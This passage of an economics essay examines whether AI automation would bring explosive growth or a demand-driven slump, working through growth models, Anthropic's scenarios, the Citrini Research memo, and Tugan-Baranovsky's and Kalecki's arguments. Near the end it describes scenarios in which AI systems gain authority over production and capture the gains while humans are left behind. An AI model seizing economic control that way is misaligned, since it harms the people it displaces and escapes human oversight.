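where K is all capital and L is the number of people.

| Capital | Output without robots | Output with robots |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $100 | $212.50 |
| $800 | $141 | $412.50 |
| $1,600 | $200 | $812.50 |

Each extra dollar of capital now adds 50 cents of output a year, however much capital there already is. People invest 10 of those 50 cents and 5 cents of the dollar wears out, so growth settles at about 5% a year without any further inventions. In general, the long-run growth rate is

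s × A − d

where s is the share of output invested, A is yearly output per dollar of capital and d is the share of capital that wears out. If the robot cost a quarter as much, A would be 1 and growth would be 15%. If people also invested 40% of output, growth would be 35%. So automation alone doesn't make growth explosive, since the machines also have to be cheap and somebody has to keep investing in them.

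In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, since revised), Trammell and Korinek work through many versions of this model. In the simplest, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and if A keeps rising, so does the growth rate. They also allow for land and other natural resources, which nobody can manufacture. If these earn 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20%.

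### AI that does research

Machines could also speed up growth by inventing things. In the US economy as a whole, each doubling of research effort seems to yield only about a third of a doubling in technology. Suppose AI does the research, and better technology adds AI researchers in proportion. A doubling of effort then improves technology by 26%, which adds 26% more researchers, who improve it by another 8%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If each doubling of effort yielded more than one doubling in technology, the gains would grow with each round. Trammell and Korinek report estimates of about 5 doublings for computer chips and a little over 1 for software.

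Korinek (2026) presented these feedback loops in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England. They come from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a May 2026 paper he wrote with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden. In related work by Davidson and colleagues that the survey cites, better chips and better software both increase the effective number of AI researchers. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

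These loops need somebody to keep paying for chips. In some older growth models, inventors hold back because the next invention would wipe out their profits too soon, so automating research may not raise growth. The obstacle in those models is competition from other inventors, but they show that faster growth can be possible without anyone finding it worthwhile to pursue.

Earlier forecasts used much the same mechanisms. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assessed the chance of growth above 30% a year by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They calculated that explosive growth would require a doubling of machines to raise output by only about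 60%, because new ideas from AI researchers would make up the difference. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a later model in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70% of them.

### Who buys the output in these models

In the example, before robots arrive, workers earn $50 and spend it all, while owners consume $30 and invest $20. Afterwards the economy can produce $212.50 of output, but competition from robots cuts workers' total pay to $12.50. If investment is still a fifth of output, or $42.50, owners have to consume $157.50 for all the output to be sold, more than five times as much as before. If they kept consuming $30, total spending would be at most $85, less than the $100 spent before robots.

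The growth equation rules out a general glut by assuming Say's law. It treats every dollar of output as either consumed or invested and every machine as in use. The BIS writes in its 2026 annual report that such models "assume that consumer demand keeps pace with supply". *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) drops that assumption and finds that growth can stall.

Supply-side modellers have a serious defence, which is that capital would earn so much that its owners would want to invest. In the example, an extra dollar of equipment before automation adds 12.5 cents of output a year and loses 5 cents to wear, so it earns 7.5%. After automation it earns 45%. Korinek equates the natural rate of interest in a fully automated economy with the return on capital. At 45%, people would rather invest than hold cash, so the lower bound on interest rates would hardly matter.

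But a machine earns a 45% return only if its output sells. If firms expect few customers, they will expect a lower return and invest less, and the natural rate will fall. Korinek allows for something like this during the transition. He argues that investment in AI pushes the natural rate up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more and push it down. He recommends fiscal policy if layoffs leave parts of the economy short of demand. Like Solow, he can leave demand out of the growth model because he expects governments to deal with it separately.

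Explosive growth also depends on how much the owners of capital want to consume. Trammell and Korinek show that with standard preferences, high returns lead owners to postpone some consumption, but their consumption then grows explosively as well. Saving could fall fast enough to stop the explosion only if extra consumption lost its value quickly enough as people got richer. Forecasts of explosive growth assume that it won't, as Ricardo assumed about the rich.

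The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu, argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. But it also holds that shortfalls in demand are temporary and that Say's law is true in the long run, which removes most of the objection. It further claims that production must turn into income, and therefore into demand for human labour. The first part is correct, but the second doesn't follow, because nothing in the national accounts requires that income to be wages.

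### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled the US economy to 2030 for a research institute run by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They estimate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks AI can help with, the share of cases in which people use it, the cost it saves each time, and labour's share of income. In their "substantial" scenario, AI can help with 30% of tasks, people use it in 40% of cases, and it cuts the cost by a little over a third (0.45 in logarithms). Labour earns 60% of income, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3%. Output rises by more because firms also add capital.

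| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and they state what their model leaves out. It has no business cycles, and unemployment can't reduce sales and cause more layoffs. The 11.9% unemployment in the extreme scenario comes from office workers struggling to find other kinds of work. Research funding can't run short either, because the government pays for research with a tax that takes a fixed share of output.

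In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn only 0.5% more than they would without AI, while owners of capital earn 81% more. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a public version of the model, describes the challenge in such a world as sharing the gains broadly. In this model, sharing the gains is a question of fairness, because who gets the income does not affect how much firms can sell.

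Korinek and colleagues don't specify how output divides between consumption and investment, and they note that foreigners might finance some of the capital. In their extreme scenario, the economy has 56% more capital by 2030 than it would without AI. Capital normally equals about 3.5 years of output in the model, so the extra capital is worth about two years of output, and firms would have to build it in roughly three and a half years. The extra output from AI would cover only a fraction of that. If firms wanted to build that much, the economy would be short of savings, which is the opposite of a glut. A glut would require firms to lose confidence in their future sales and cancel their investment plans.

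### Moll and Imas's objection

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that growth theory permits double-digit growth but think it extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They dispute several forecasts, including 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. They also cite Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who told people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They take this to mean growth of 100% a year, although three doublings over the decade would need only about 23% a year.

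One suggestion is to ask how rich people will be in 15 years and then work out the growth rate. If they will be twice as rich, growth averages 4.7% a year.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

The exercise is good for exposing forecasts made without considering what they imply. It is weak evidence about the future, though, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from living in slow-growing economies. China grew by about 10% a year in the 2000s, which would have sounded absurd to most Europeans at the time, although China was catching up with richer countries.

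Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires all of these to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, with no large shift towards things that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

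The second assumption concerns the shift in spending, in which supply is still the limit. The third covers both the spending shortfall and the demand bottleneck, so it is the only one of the five that addresses the complaints of Malthus and Sismondi. The forecasts may not need the fifth. In the robot example, growth reaches 15% with no improvement in technology after the robots become cheap, so a forecaster could drop the fifth assumption and still get double-digit growth by strengthening the first.

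Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. That would still be at least double the usual American rate, and it is close to the 5.4% growth in 2030 under the substantial scenario.

Ben Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless, by the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, so each side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%. Imas is not part of the bet.

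Moll would win if output per person grew by 12% a year, even though he and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely. The bet also can't show whether supply or demand was the obstacle. Moll would win if AI proved less useful than expected, or if it worked brilliantly but nobody could afford the output. Under the peak rule, recovering from a slump doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 the next year, it would have grown by nearly 18% without exceeding its earlier peak.

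### Five years and thirty years

Leaving out slumps makes sense in a thirty-year forecast. Suppose potential output grows by 10% a year, and in the final year a slump holds actual output 10% below it. Average growth over the thirty years is then 9.6% a year, which is well within the error of any such forecast. Over five years, it is 7.7%. A slump would not change either average if the economy recovered fully before the final year, and a thirty-year forecast leaves far more time for that.

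An American economist in 1929 who forecast output for 1933 by counting workers and factories would have missed the Great Depression. Anthropic's scenarios cover a similarly short period.

Explosive growth would make the short-run problem worse, because spending would have to keep up with a much faster rise in capacity. If potential output grew by 30% a year and spending by 10%, the economy would be 15% below potential after one year and 28% below after two. If potential grew by 3% and spending by 2%, a 15% gap would take about 17 years to open, giving a central bank plenty of time to notice. Firms often set wages only once a year, as governments usually do with budgets, so the faster the growth a forecast predicts, the less it can assume that these adjustments will keep spending in line with capacity.

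Even long-run forecasts have to account for a demand bottleneck, because it would still hold down output after thirty years. They also have to account for demand if the labour share falls permanently towards zero. A government can borrow to support spending through a recession of two or three years, but in the robot example it would have to replace the workers' lost spending every year unless the owners raised their combined consumption and investment to four times the previous level.

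## Could automation cause a slump by cutting wages?

In the robot example, competition from machines cut workers' total pay by three quarters, and owners had to spend far more than before for the economy to sell all it could make. The memo that described "Ghost GDP", Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), tells a similar story that leads to a recession. It is written as a report from June 2028, when AI has replaced so many American office workers that unemployment is 10.2%. Share prices have fallen 38% from their peak, and the labour share has fallen from 56% to 46% in four years. Citrini Research presented this as a scenario, not a prediction, but actual share prices fell the week the memo came out, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo might be partly to blame.

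### How the spiral works

Companies in the scenario lay off staff whose work AI can do, then spend the savings on better AI, which lets them lay off more. The people who lost their jobs buy less, so the companies that sell to them lose revenue and automate to protect their profits. Citrini Research called this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake".

Falling sales would normally make companies invest less, which would slow automation. Citrini Research anticipated this objection and gave the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The company has quadrupled its AI budget while cutting its total costs by $15 million, so it would do this even if it expected no growth. This is a reasonable answer, because firms buy labour-saving equipment to cut costs as well as to expand.

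Who loses their job also matters. In the scenario, office workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary consumer spending. A product manager on $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers. Laid-off office workers live on their savings at first, so the official figures show the damage two or three quarters late. Some then struggle to pay their mortgages. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep roughly the incomes they had.

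### Where the money goes

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied that "Ghost GDP" cannot exist, because every dollar of output is income to somebody. In the example, the company's staff lose $30 million, of which half goes to AI suppliers and half becomes extra profit. Suppose, as in Imas's illustration, that staff spend 90 cents of each dollar and the owners of the company and its suppliers spend 20. The staff then consume $27 million less and the owners $6 million more. Every dollar is still somebody's income, but consumption is $21 million lower, and total spending can hold up only if investment rises by the same amount.

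For the whole economy, a ten-point fall in the labour share would lower consumption by about 7% of output. Albrecht thinks the technology companies' spending on data centres in the scenario solves this problem, but the extra investment is too small. Citrini Research has them spending $150–200 billion a quarter, or $600–800 billion a year. AI investment had already reached $650 billion, or 2% of US output, by February 2026, according to *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities' reply to the memo. The boom in the scenario therefore adds at most about half a percent of output to investment. Part of that buys chips made in Taiwan, which count as Taiwan's output. And when an ordinary company pays for AI services, statisticians treat the payment as a running cost, so it adds nothing to investment.

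Output can't hold up while consumption collapses and investment barely moves. Citrini Research was therefore wrong to write, in a scenario narrated from June 2028, that "The output is still there." But the same scenario has real output shrinking for two consecutive quarters by mid-2027, and a recession is consistent with the national accounts.

Some critics claimed more than can be justified by the accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports Flight's argument that the scenario requires labour income to collapse and owners to spend none of their gains. It requires much less, since owners in the example consume a fifth of their gains and spending still falls unless they invest most of the rest. The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in the journalist Josh Barro's newsletter, thought it absurd that productivity gains which raise most people's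 real incomes could make consumption collapse. He is right about that case, but the dispute is about whether most people's incomes would rise.

Lichtenberg also reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky supported Citrini Research by pointing to Engels' pause. The comparison supports the critics as much as it supports the memo. During the pause, British workers' share of output also fell by about ten points, but owners consumed or invested what the workers lost. The owners had roughly half a century to find uses for the money, though, while Citrini Research allows four years.

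The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complained that without an explicit model nobody can tell why the economy in the memo crashes. He saw two vaguely plausible routes to a crash and thought neither very likely. One is a financial crisis set off by failing businesses. Much of this happens in the memo, where software companies default on loans that life insurers hold. Such a crisis could cause a recession even if the labour share never moved, so it would not confirm that automation can cause a slump by cutting wages.

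### Prices, new goods and scarce computing power

*Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog associated with the economist Tyler Cowen, argues that there is not. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the work people can. According to the post, AI would bring wonderful new things to buy, so few people would leave their money unspent. Falling prices would let everyone buy more with their cash, and the Federal Reserve could still create money for people to invest. AI companies could earn billions only if prices were low enough for most people to buy a great deal.

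The point about revenue is weaker than it looks, because the extra $15 million for AI suppliers in Citrini Research's example comes out of another company's wage bill. AI companies could earn a lot this way for several years while consumers bought no more than before. Eventually there would be few wages left to cut, and AI companies would need their customers' sales to grow.

Falling prices help people who have cash, but this Pigou effect is weak, and deflation also raises the real burden of debt. If wages and prices both fell by a fifth, a mortgage payment that took 25% of a household's income would take 31%, so rapid deflation would worsen the mortgage problem that worries Citrini Research.

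Marginal Revolution adds that a liquidity trap, in which people hoard money because interest rates can fall no further, applies only to cash, and that most money now earns interest. Interest rates still have a lower bound, though, because savers can switch to cash.

Albrecht argues that prices provide the missing brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. This works in a single market such as software, because a fall in its price doesn't change most buyers' incomes. It is less reliable when pay falls across the economy, because buyers then have less to spend even though prices are lower. Albrecht faults Citrini Research for generalizing from a few companies to the whole economy, but similarly generalizes from one market to all of them.

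His argument about jobs is stronger. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care work. To do an hour's worth of human care work, AI gives up ten hours' worth of human coding, while a person gives up only one. It is therefore more efficient for people to do the care work, even though AI is better at both. Because of this comparative advantage, people will always have something to do as long as AI capacity is scarce, but that doesn't guarantee what the work will pay. The former product manager who drives for Uber has a job, but she has 75% less to spend.

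Flight argued that computing power would stay scarce. Replacing office workers would take vastly more of it than companies use now, and the extra demand would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. That would slow the fall in wages and encourage companies to build data centres, which would add to spending. But this protects wages only until companies have built enough data centres.

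He also cited signs that the layoffs were not happening, such as an 11% rise in job advertisements for software engineers. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, show why studies that find no job losses are weak reassurance. They calculated what employment would be if all the time that workers save with AI had turned into lost jobs. Neither of their two main estimates from US survey data was precise enough to rule this out.

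### How far would wages have to fall?

Imas's model puts numbers on the argument. Besides what workers and owners spend out of their incomes, there is baseline consumption, which does not depend on income and is worth 38 at the start. Imas sets investment at zero, so output equals consumption:

output = baseline consumption / (1 − m)

where m is the marginal propensity to consume for the whole economy:

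m = 0.9 × labour share + 0.2 × (1 − labour share)

With a labour share of 60%, m is 0.62 and output is 38 / 0.38, or 100. Then AI takes over most work and the labour share drops to 5%. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40. Now m is 0.235 and output is 40 / 0.765, or about 52, even though the machines could make far more than 100.

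The result depends heavily on how much baseline consumption rises:

| Baseline consumption after AI | Labour share below which output falls |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | output cannot fall |

If baseline consumption rises from 38 to 80, output stays at 100 even when workers earn nothing. But the economy would then be no bigger than before, however much its machines could make, and a forecast of explosive growth would be badly wrong.

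Lower prices alone don't keep output from falling in this model. If people spent the same number of dollars on baseline consumption after the 30% price cut, they would buy 54 units, and output would be about 71, still well below 100. With baseline consumption at 54 units, output would not fall as long as the labour share stayed above 37%.

It is also unclear who pays for the baseline consumption. After the collapse, workers earn less than 3 of the 52 units of income, while baseline consumption is 40. Workers could buy their share of it only by using up savings, borrowing or receiving transfers. Savings run out, so without transfers the slump would get worse. If the owners do most of the baseline consumption instead, they are less thrifty than the figure of 20 cents implies.

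Owners' savings have nowhere to go in this version because there is no investment. Imas adds it in another version, where investment starts at 15% of output and firms need $3 of capital for each $1 of yearly output. Baseline consumption then has to be 23 for output to be 100. When the labour share drops to 5%, keeping output at 100 would take investment of more than half of output. If firms go on investing 15%, output is

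23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15)

or about 37. Investment makes the slump deeper here, because firms that sell less also replace fewer machines.

But firms would probably need more than the assumed $3 of capital per dollar of output once machines do nearly all the work. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, if the interest rate stays the same, the capital firms want per dollar of output rises in proportion to capital's share of income. That share goes from 40% to 95% here, so firms would want about $7 of capital per dollar of output, and replacing worn-out machines would take about 36% of output. Output would settle near 56, which is still a deep slump, although firms would have to add about a third to their capital on the way there, supporting spending for a while.

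Imas gives several reasons to doubt that output would fall. The labour share would probably fall gradually and by less, new products would tempt wealthy owners to spend, and governments would step in. These are good reasons, but they don't rule out slow growth.

### What the central bank does

Imas's slump lasts only if interest rates can't fall far enough, so the central bank's behavior matters. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, capital's share of income rises one-for-one with the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers spend all their wages, while owners value wealth as well as consumption and so save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so there can be unemployment.

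In their numerical example, capital's share rises from 40% to 43%, enough to raise potential output by 10%. Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so output depends on how much owners spend on consumption and new machines. That amount stays at 40, out of an initial income of 100, because firms want more machines for each unit they sell but expect to sell fewer units, and the two effects cancel. Owners therefore still earn 40. Since that is now 43% of income, total income falls to 93.

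| | Before | After, with a fixed real interest rate | After, with full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Wages | 60 | 53 | 63 |

In the middle column, workers lose nearly 12% of their income, while owners lose nothing. The size of the slump depends only on the change in income shares, not on the size of the productivity gain. If the labour share fell from 56% to 46%, as in Citrini Research's scenario, output would drop by almost a fifth.

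This is a pessimistic scenario. Nobody in the model holds cash or government debt on balance, so falling prices make no one richer. The central bank also keeps the real interest rate fixed for decades as unemployment rises, which is a very passive response. Fornaro and Wolf use this case only as a benchmark.

In the last column, the central bank keeps everyone employed. Investment leads the boom because firms need more machines to use the new technology. Workers' consumption falls at first, then rises above its starting level.

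Keeping full employment brings inflation early on. In the first year the labour share drops from 60% to 58.5%, while output per worker rises by less than half a percent because firms have not yet built the new machines. Employers will keep everyone on only if real pay falls by about 2%. They rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise by about 2% instead. A central bank that refused to accept this inflation would have to raise interest rates, which would put people out of work.

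Marginal Revolution expects rapid deflation, and Kevin Warsh, whom Fornaro and Wolf describe as a possible next chairman of the Federal Reserve, has also argued that AI pushes prices down. The disagreement is about how productive AI is. If it does a task only slightly more cheaply than people, it depresses wages without making goods much cheaper, and prices have to rise relative to pay. If it is far more productive than people, as forecasts of explosive growth assume, falling costs should push prices down.

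Once the investment boom ends, the natural rate falls below where it started because workers receive a smaller share of income. In the example, the real interest rate on bonds starts at 0.5% and cannot go below zero. The natural rate falls by a little under one point, so the central bank hits the lower bound and the economy gets stuck with unemployment and low investment.

Half a point is very little room for a central bank to cut interest rates. With a natural rate of 1% and inflation at 2%, it can cut by about three points before rates reach zero. A three-point fall in the labour share would use up far less than that. A ten-point fall might use up all of it, if each point lowered the natural rate by as much as in the example.

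Fornaro and Wolf concede that their view of AI is pessimistic because they model only automation. If AI also speeds up invention, people may expect much higher incomes, and firms and owners would spend more now. A forecaster who expects explosive growth must assume something like this, so the slump result applies better to AI that replaces workers without transforming the economy.

### Why firms would not hold back

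Each firm does best by automating, regardless of what its rivals do, even if this shrinks the market they share. An example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, and each employs 100 workers at $50,000. AI can do each job for $30,000. A laid-off worker recovers a quarter of the lost pay through benefits or another job, and would have spent 80% of the unrecovered pay on these firms' products. Each layoff therefore reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $30,000.

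The firm that makes the layoff saves $20,000 and loses a tenth of those sales, or $3,000, so it gains $17,000. Its nine rivals together lose the other $27,000. The layoff is profitable whatever the others do, so every firm automates. If all ten replace all their workers, each saves $2 million and loses $3 million in sales. They would all have done better if none had automated, but they could not rely on a promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking it.

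If s is the saving from a layoff, ℓ the total sales it destroys and N the number of firms, a firm automates when s is greater than ℓ / N. The firms as a group gain only when s is greater than ℓ. More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

The example treats the $30,000 paid for AI as lost to the economy, when it is income for AI suppliers. Each layoff moves $50,000 from a worker to suppliers and owners, and the firms lose $30,000 of sales. If suppliers and owners consume or invest 60% of the $50,000, total spending doesn't fall. Without the suppliers' spending, the owners of the ten firms would have to spend 150% of their gain, which is impossible. So an economy can escape the trap much more easily than a single industry can.

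The example also leaves out prices. Firms in this kind of model sell everything they make at whatever price clears the market, so their revenue falls but their output doesn't have to. Customers may even get more goods for less money. The example explains why competing firms would automate more than is good for their own profits. For output to fall as well, prices or interest rates would have to adjust too slowly, as they do in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

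### What the remedies reveal about the mechanism

Imas's preferred remedy is a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil money. Citrini Research imagines Congress debating something similar. In Imas's first model, with baseline consumption at 40, output holds up if workers receive 57% of income from any source. If wages are only 5% of income, workers would need to own about 55% of capital to reach that share. This would prevent the slump without restoring any jobs, so in this model the slump comes from who receives the income rather than from the loss of work itself.

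Fornaro and Wolf prefer a wage subsidy funded by a tax on owners. In their example, a subsidy of 5% of the wage bill would bring workers' share of income back from 57% to 60%. It would also lower employers' costs, which would reduce the early inflation. In the ten-firm example, by contrast, a payment to everyone would raise sales but still leave each firm $17,000 better off for every layoff, so automation would continue as before. Only a tax on each automated job would stop it, and the right amount is $27,000, the sales that a firm's rivals lose when it automates a job.

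These remedies have to arrive in time. Citrini Research points out that the US government gets most of its revenue by taxing people's pay, so its income would fall just as more people needed help. In its scenario, receipts are 12% below forecast while the parties argue. The risk that governments will act too slowly is a better reason to fear a deep slump than the claim that they lack the tools.

The wage subsidy's effect on investment also helps show whether weak spending is the problem. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a subsidy raises investment when the economy is stuck below potential, because firms expect to sell more. At full employment it lowers investment, because workers' extra consumption forces the central bank to raise interest rates.

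## Can growth continue if most output is machines for making machines?

The slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model would not happen if owners put everything that workers stopped spending into new machines. To do that for decades, they would have to build more and more machines, many of which would make other machines. The Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued around 1900 that growth could continue this way however little people consumed.

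### Tugan-Baranovsky's last worker

Tugan-Baranovsky started from Karl Marx's tables, which divide an economy into industries that make machines and materials and industries that make consumer goods. He showed that everything could still be sold while wages shrank, as long as the industries grew in the right proportions. In his extreme case, machines replace every worker except one, who tends all the machinery and uses it to produce new machines, plus consumer goods for the owners. He thought slumps came from industries growing out of proportion, which would make them partial gluts.

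As a matter of arithmetic, growth can continue even if most output is machines for making machines. Suppose machines do all the work, each dollar of machines yields 50 cents of output a year, and a twentieth of the machines wear out each year. The owners start with $200 of machines. They consume $40 of output a year, never want to consume more, and turn the rest into new machines.

| Year | Output | Owners' consumption | Investment |
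|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| 5 | $401 | $40 | $361 |
| 10 | $2,327 | $40 | $2,287 |

Every machine is in use and all output is sold. The growth rate rises from 25% a year towards 45%, and by year 10 consumption is less than 2% of output.

Luxemburg thought this was absurd. In 1913 she asked who needed the additional machines. The answer was that firms needed them to make more consumer goods for additional workers, who were hired to make more machines. She could not see why a capitalist would expand production just to keep this going. She concluded that capitalism could grow only by selling to people outside it, such as peasants and colonies, and that it would break down when it had absorbed them all. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle raises a milder version of Luxemburg's question. She complains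 that few studies of AI ask what the higher productivity will be for, even though economic growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki judged the two arguments in an essay of 1967. His own theory shows why Tugan-Baranovsky's economy is possible. In an economy without government or foreign trade, output is divided into wages and profits, and it is also the sum of what workers consume, what owners consume and what firms invest. If workers spend all their wages, those two items cancel, which leaves

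profits = owners' consumption + investment

Owners as a group therefore earn whatever they spend. If they build enough machines, the profits to justify the machines will appear.

Kalecki objected that Tugan-Baranovsky had shown what could happen but had given no reason why owners would invest that much year after year. Suppose that in year 0 they expect poor sales and invest $30 instead of $60. Profits and output are then both $70, and 30% of the machines stand idle, which confirms the owners' fears and discourages them from investing the following year.

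Luxemburg had seen that nothing guarantees the investment, but Kalecki thought she went wrong by asking whether it made sense for capitalists as a whole. Capitalists, he wrote, "certainly do not invest as a class". Each firm builds a machine if it expects to profit from it. If capitalists did decide together, Kalecki added, they might do what Tugan-Baranovsky described. He also thought Luxemburg had exaggerated how much outside markets help, because exports add to demand only to the extent that they exceed imports.

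An economy that mostly makes machines does not seem contradictory, so asking who will buy all the output does not refute forecasts of explosive growth. But forecasters still have to explain why firms would keep investing.

### Can AI companies be the customers?

cousin_it offers an explanation. Demand is not valuable in itself, the post argues, because anyone with spare food could feed it to lions, who would happily eat it and give nothing back. Buyers matter for what they offer in return, and AI companies can offer one another work. If the reader insists on a final good at the end of the chain, cousin_it proposes growth itself. Companies would buy, produce and sell in order to own more land and machines, and competition would force those with a few humans in charge to behave like those with none.

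This gives Luxemburg's capitalists a motive, since a company that stopped growing would lose ground to rivals that didn't. But the assumption is more demanding than it looks, because a company that cared only about its size would need owners who never wanted money from it, or no owners. Existing AI companies have shareholders who eventually want dividends to spend, and lenders who want to be repaid.

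cousin_it's economy would also be a bad place for people. The post compares them to the native creatures in the video game *Factorio*, who live among the player's growing factories. A creature that offers twigs in exchange for water will get nowhere, because the factory can use the water to make goods that are worth far more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which AI systems gain authority over production, growth accelerates, and the AI captures the gains. Neither scenario involves a glut.

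The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related argument by comparing AIs with people. When a country's population grows, it gains both workers and customers, and nobody expects the newcomers to cause a permanent glut. Byrnes thinks the same reasoning holds if the newcomers are AIs.

One critic replied that people consume things for their own sake, whereas an AI spends money only to make more of it. Byrnes answered that people also fund ambitious projects, such as the rocket company into which Jeff Bezos puts about $2 billion a year. He argued that the economy would not collapse if everybody bought rockets instead of films, and that an AI trying to cure cancer would likewise buy laboratories and equipment. The critic thought the effect on the economy would depend on whether the spenders expected a profit. If every listed company suddenly put its funds into rockets, lenders and shareholders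 would reassess the companies' value, and the result would look like a crash.

Both have a point. Spending on a project without expecting a return works like consumption and can support demand indefinitely, but spending that is supposed to pay for itself depends on later sales. The comparison with population also leaves out who gets the money. An immigrant who is paid $50,000 soon spends most of it in shops and on rent, whereas $50,000 paid for AI services goes to electricity suppliers, chip makers and the AI's owners, so the added demand depends on what they do with it. Byrnes's argument holds regardless of what they do only for AIs that control money and want to buy things.

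Even a thriving economy of AI companies might look small in GDP, because national accounts subtract inputs, such as the electricity a company uses to serve a customer, to avoid counting them twice. Byrnes gives the example of food for an enslaved farm worker, which would count as an input, like fuel for a tractor. If the worker were freed and bought the same food, it would count as consumption and measured output would rise. Of the purchases that AI companies make from one another, only those of lasting things such as machines, buildings and software would add to GDP. Korinek treats the human and AI economies as developing in parallel and has worked on ways to measure the second. In an economy without consumers, a forecast of 30% GDP growth is almost entirely a claim about investment.

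### How much investment explosive growth needs

If capital grows as fast as output, the investment it takes is easy to work out. Firms have to replace the capital that wears out, and then add enough for the stock to grow at the same rate as output. As a share of output, this comes to

investment share = v × (g + d)

where v is the capital-output ratio (the value of the capital divided by yearly output), g is the growth rate and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. This is the growth equation from the robot example, rearranged, with v in place of 1/A. If 5% of capital wears out each year, the required shares are:

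| Growth per year | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 14% | 21% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 30% | 35% | 70% | 105% |

The right-hand column roughly describes rich countries today, and the United States does invest a little over a fifth of its output. Growth of 5%, the upper end of Moll and Imas's baseline, would require investing 30% of output. Growth of 10% would require 45%, which is close to what China invested when it grew that fast. Growth of 30% is impossible at this ratio, because people would have to invest more than they produced, and the world can't import the difference.

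Malthus feared that people would save too much, but at 30% growth, firms would want so much capital that savings would be scarce. Even if the capital stock were just twice annual output, people could consume only 30% of what they produced.

Explosive growth therefore needs either a very high saving rate or a low capital-output ratio, and automation could raise or lower that ratio. In the robot example it fell from 4 to 2 because the robots were cheap for the work they did. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, near-total automation at an unchanged interest rate raises it to about 7, so growth of 10% would require investing 105% of output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also predicts that physical capital will become the new bottleneck once AI no longer needs human thinking to complement it.

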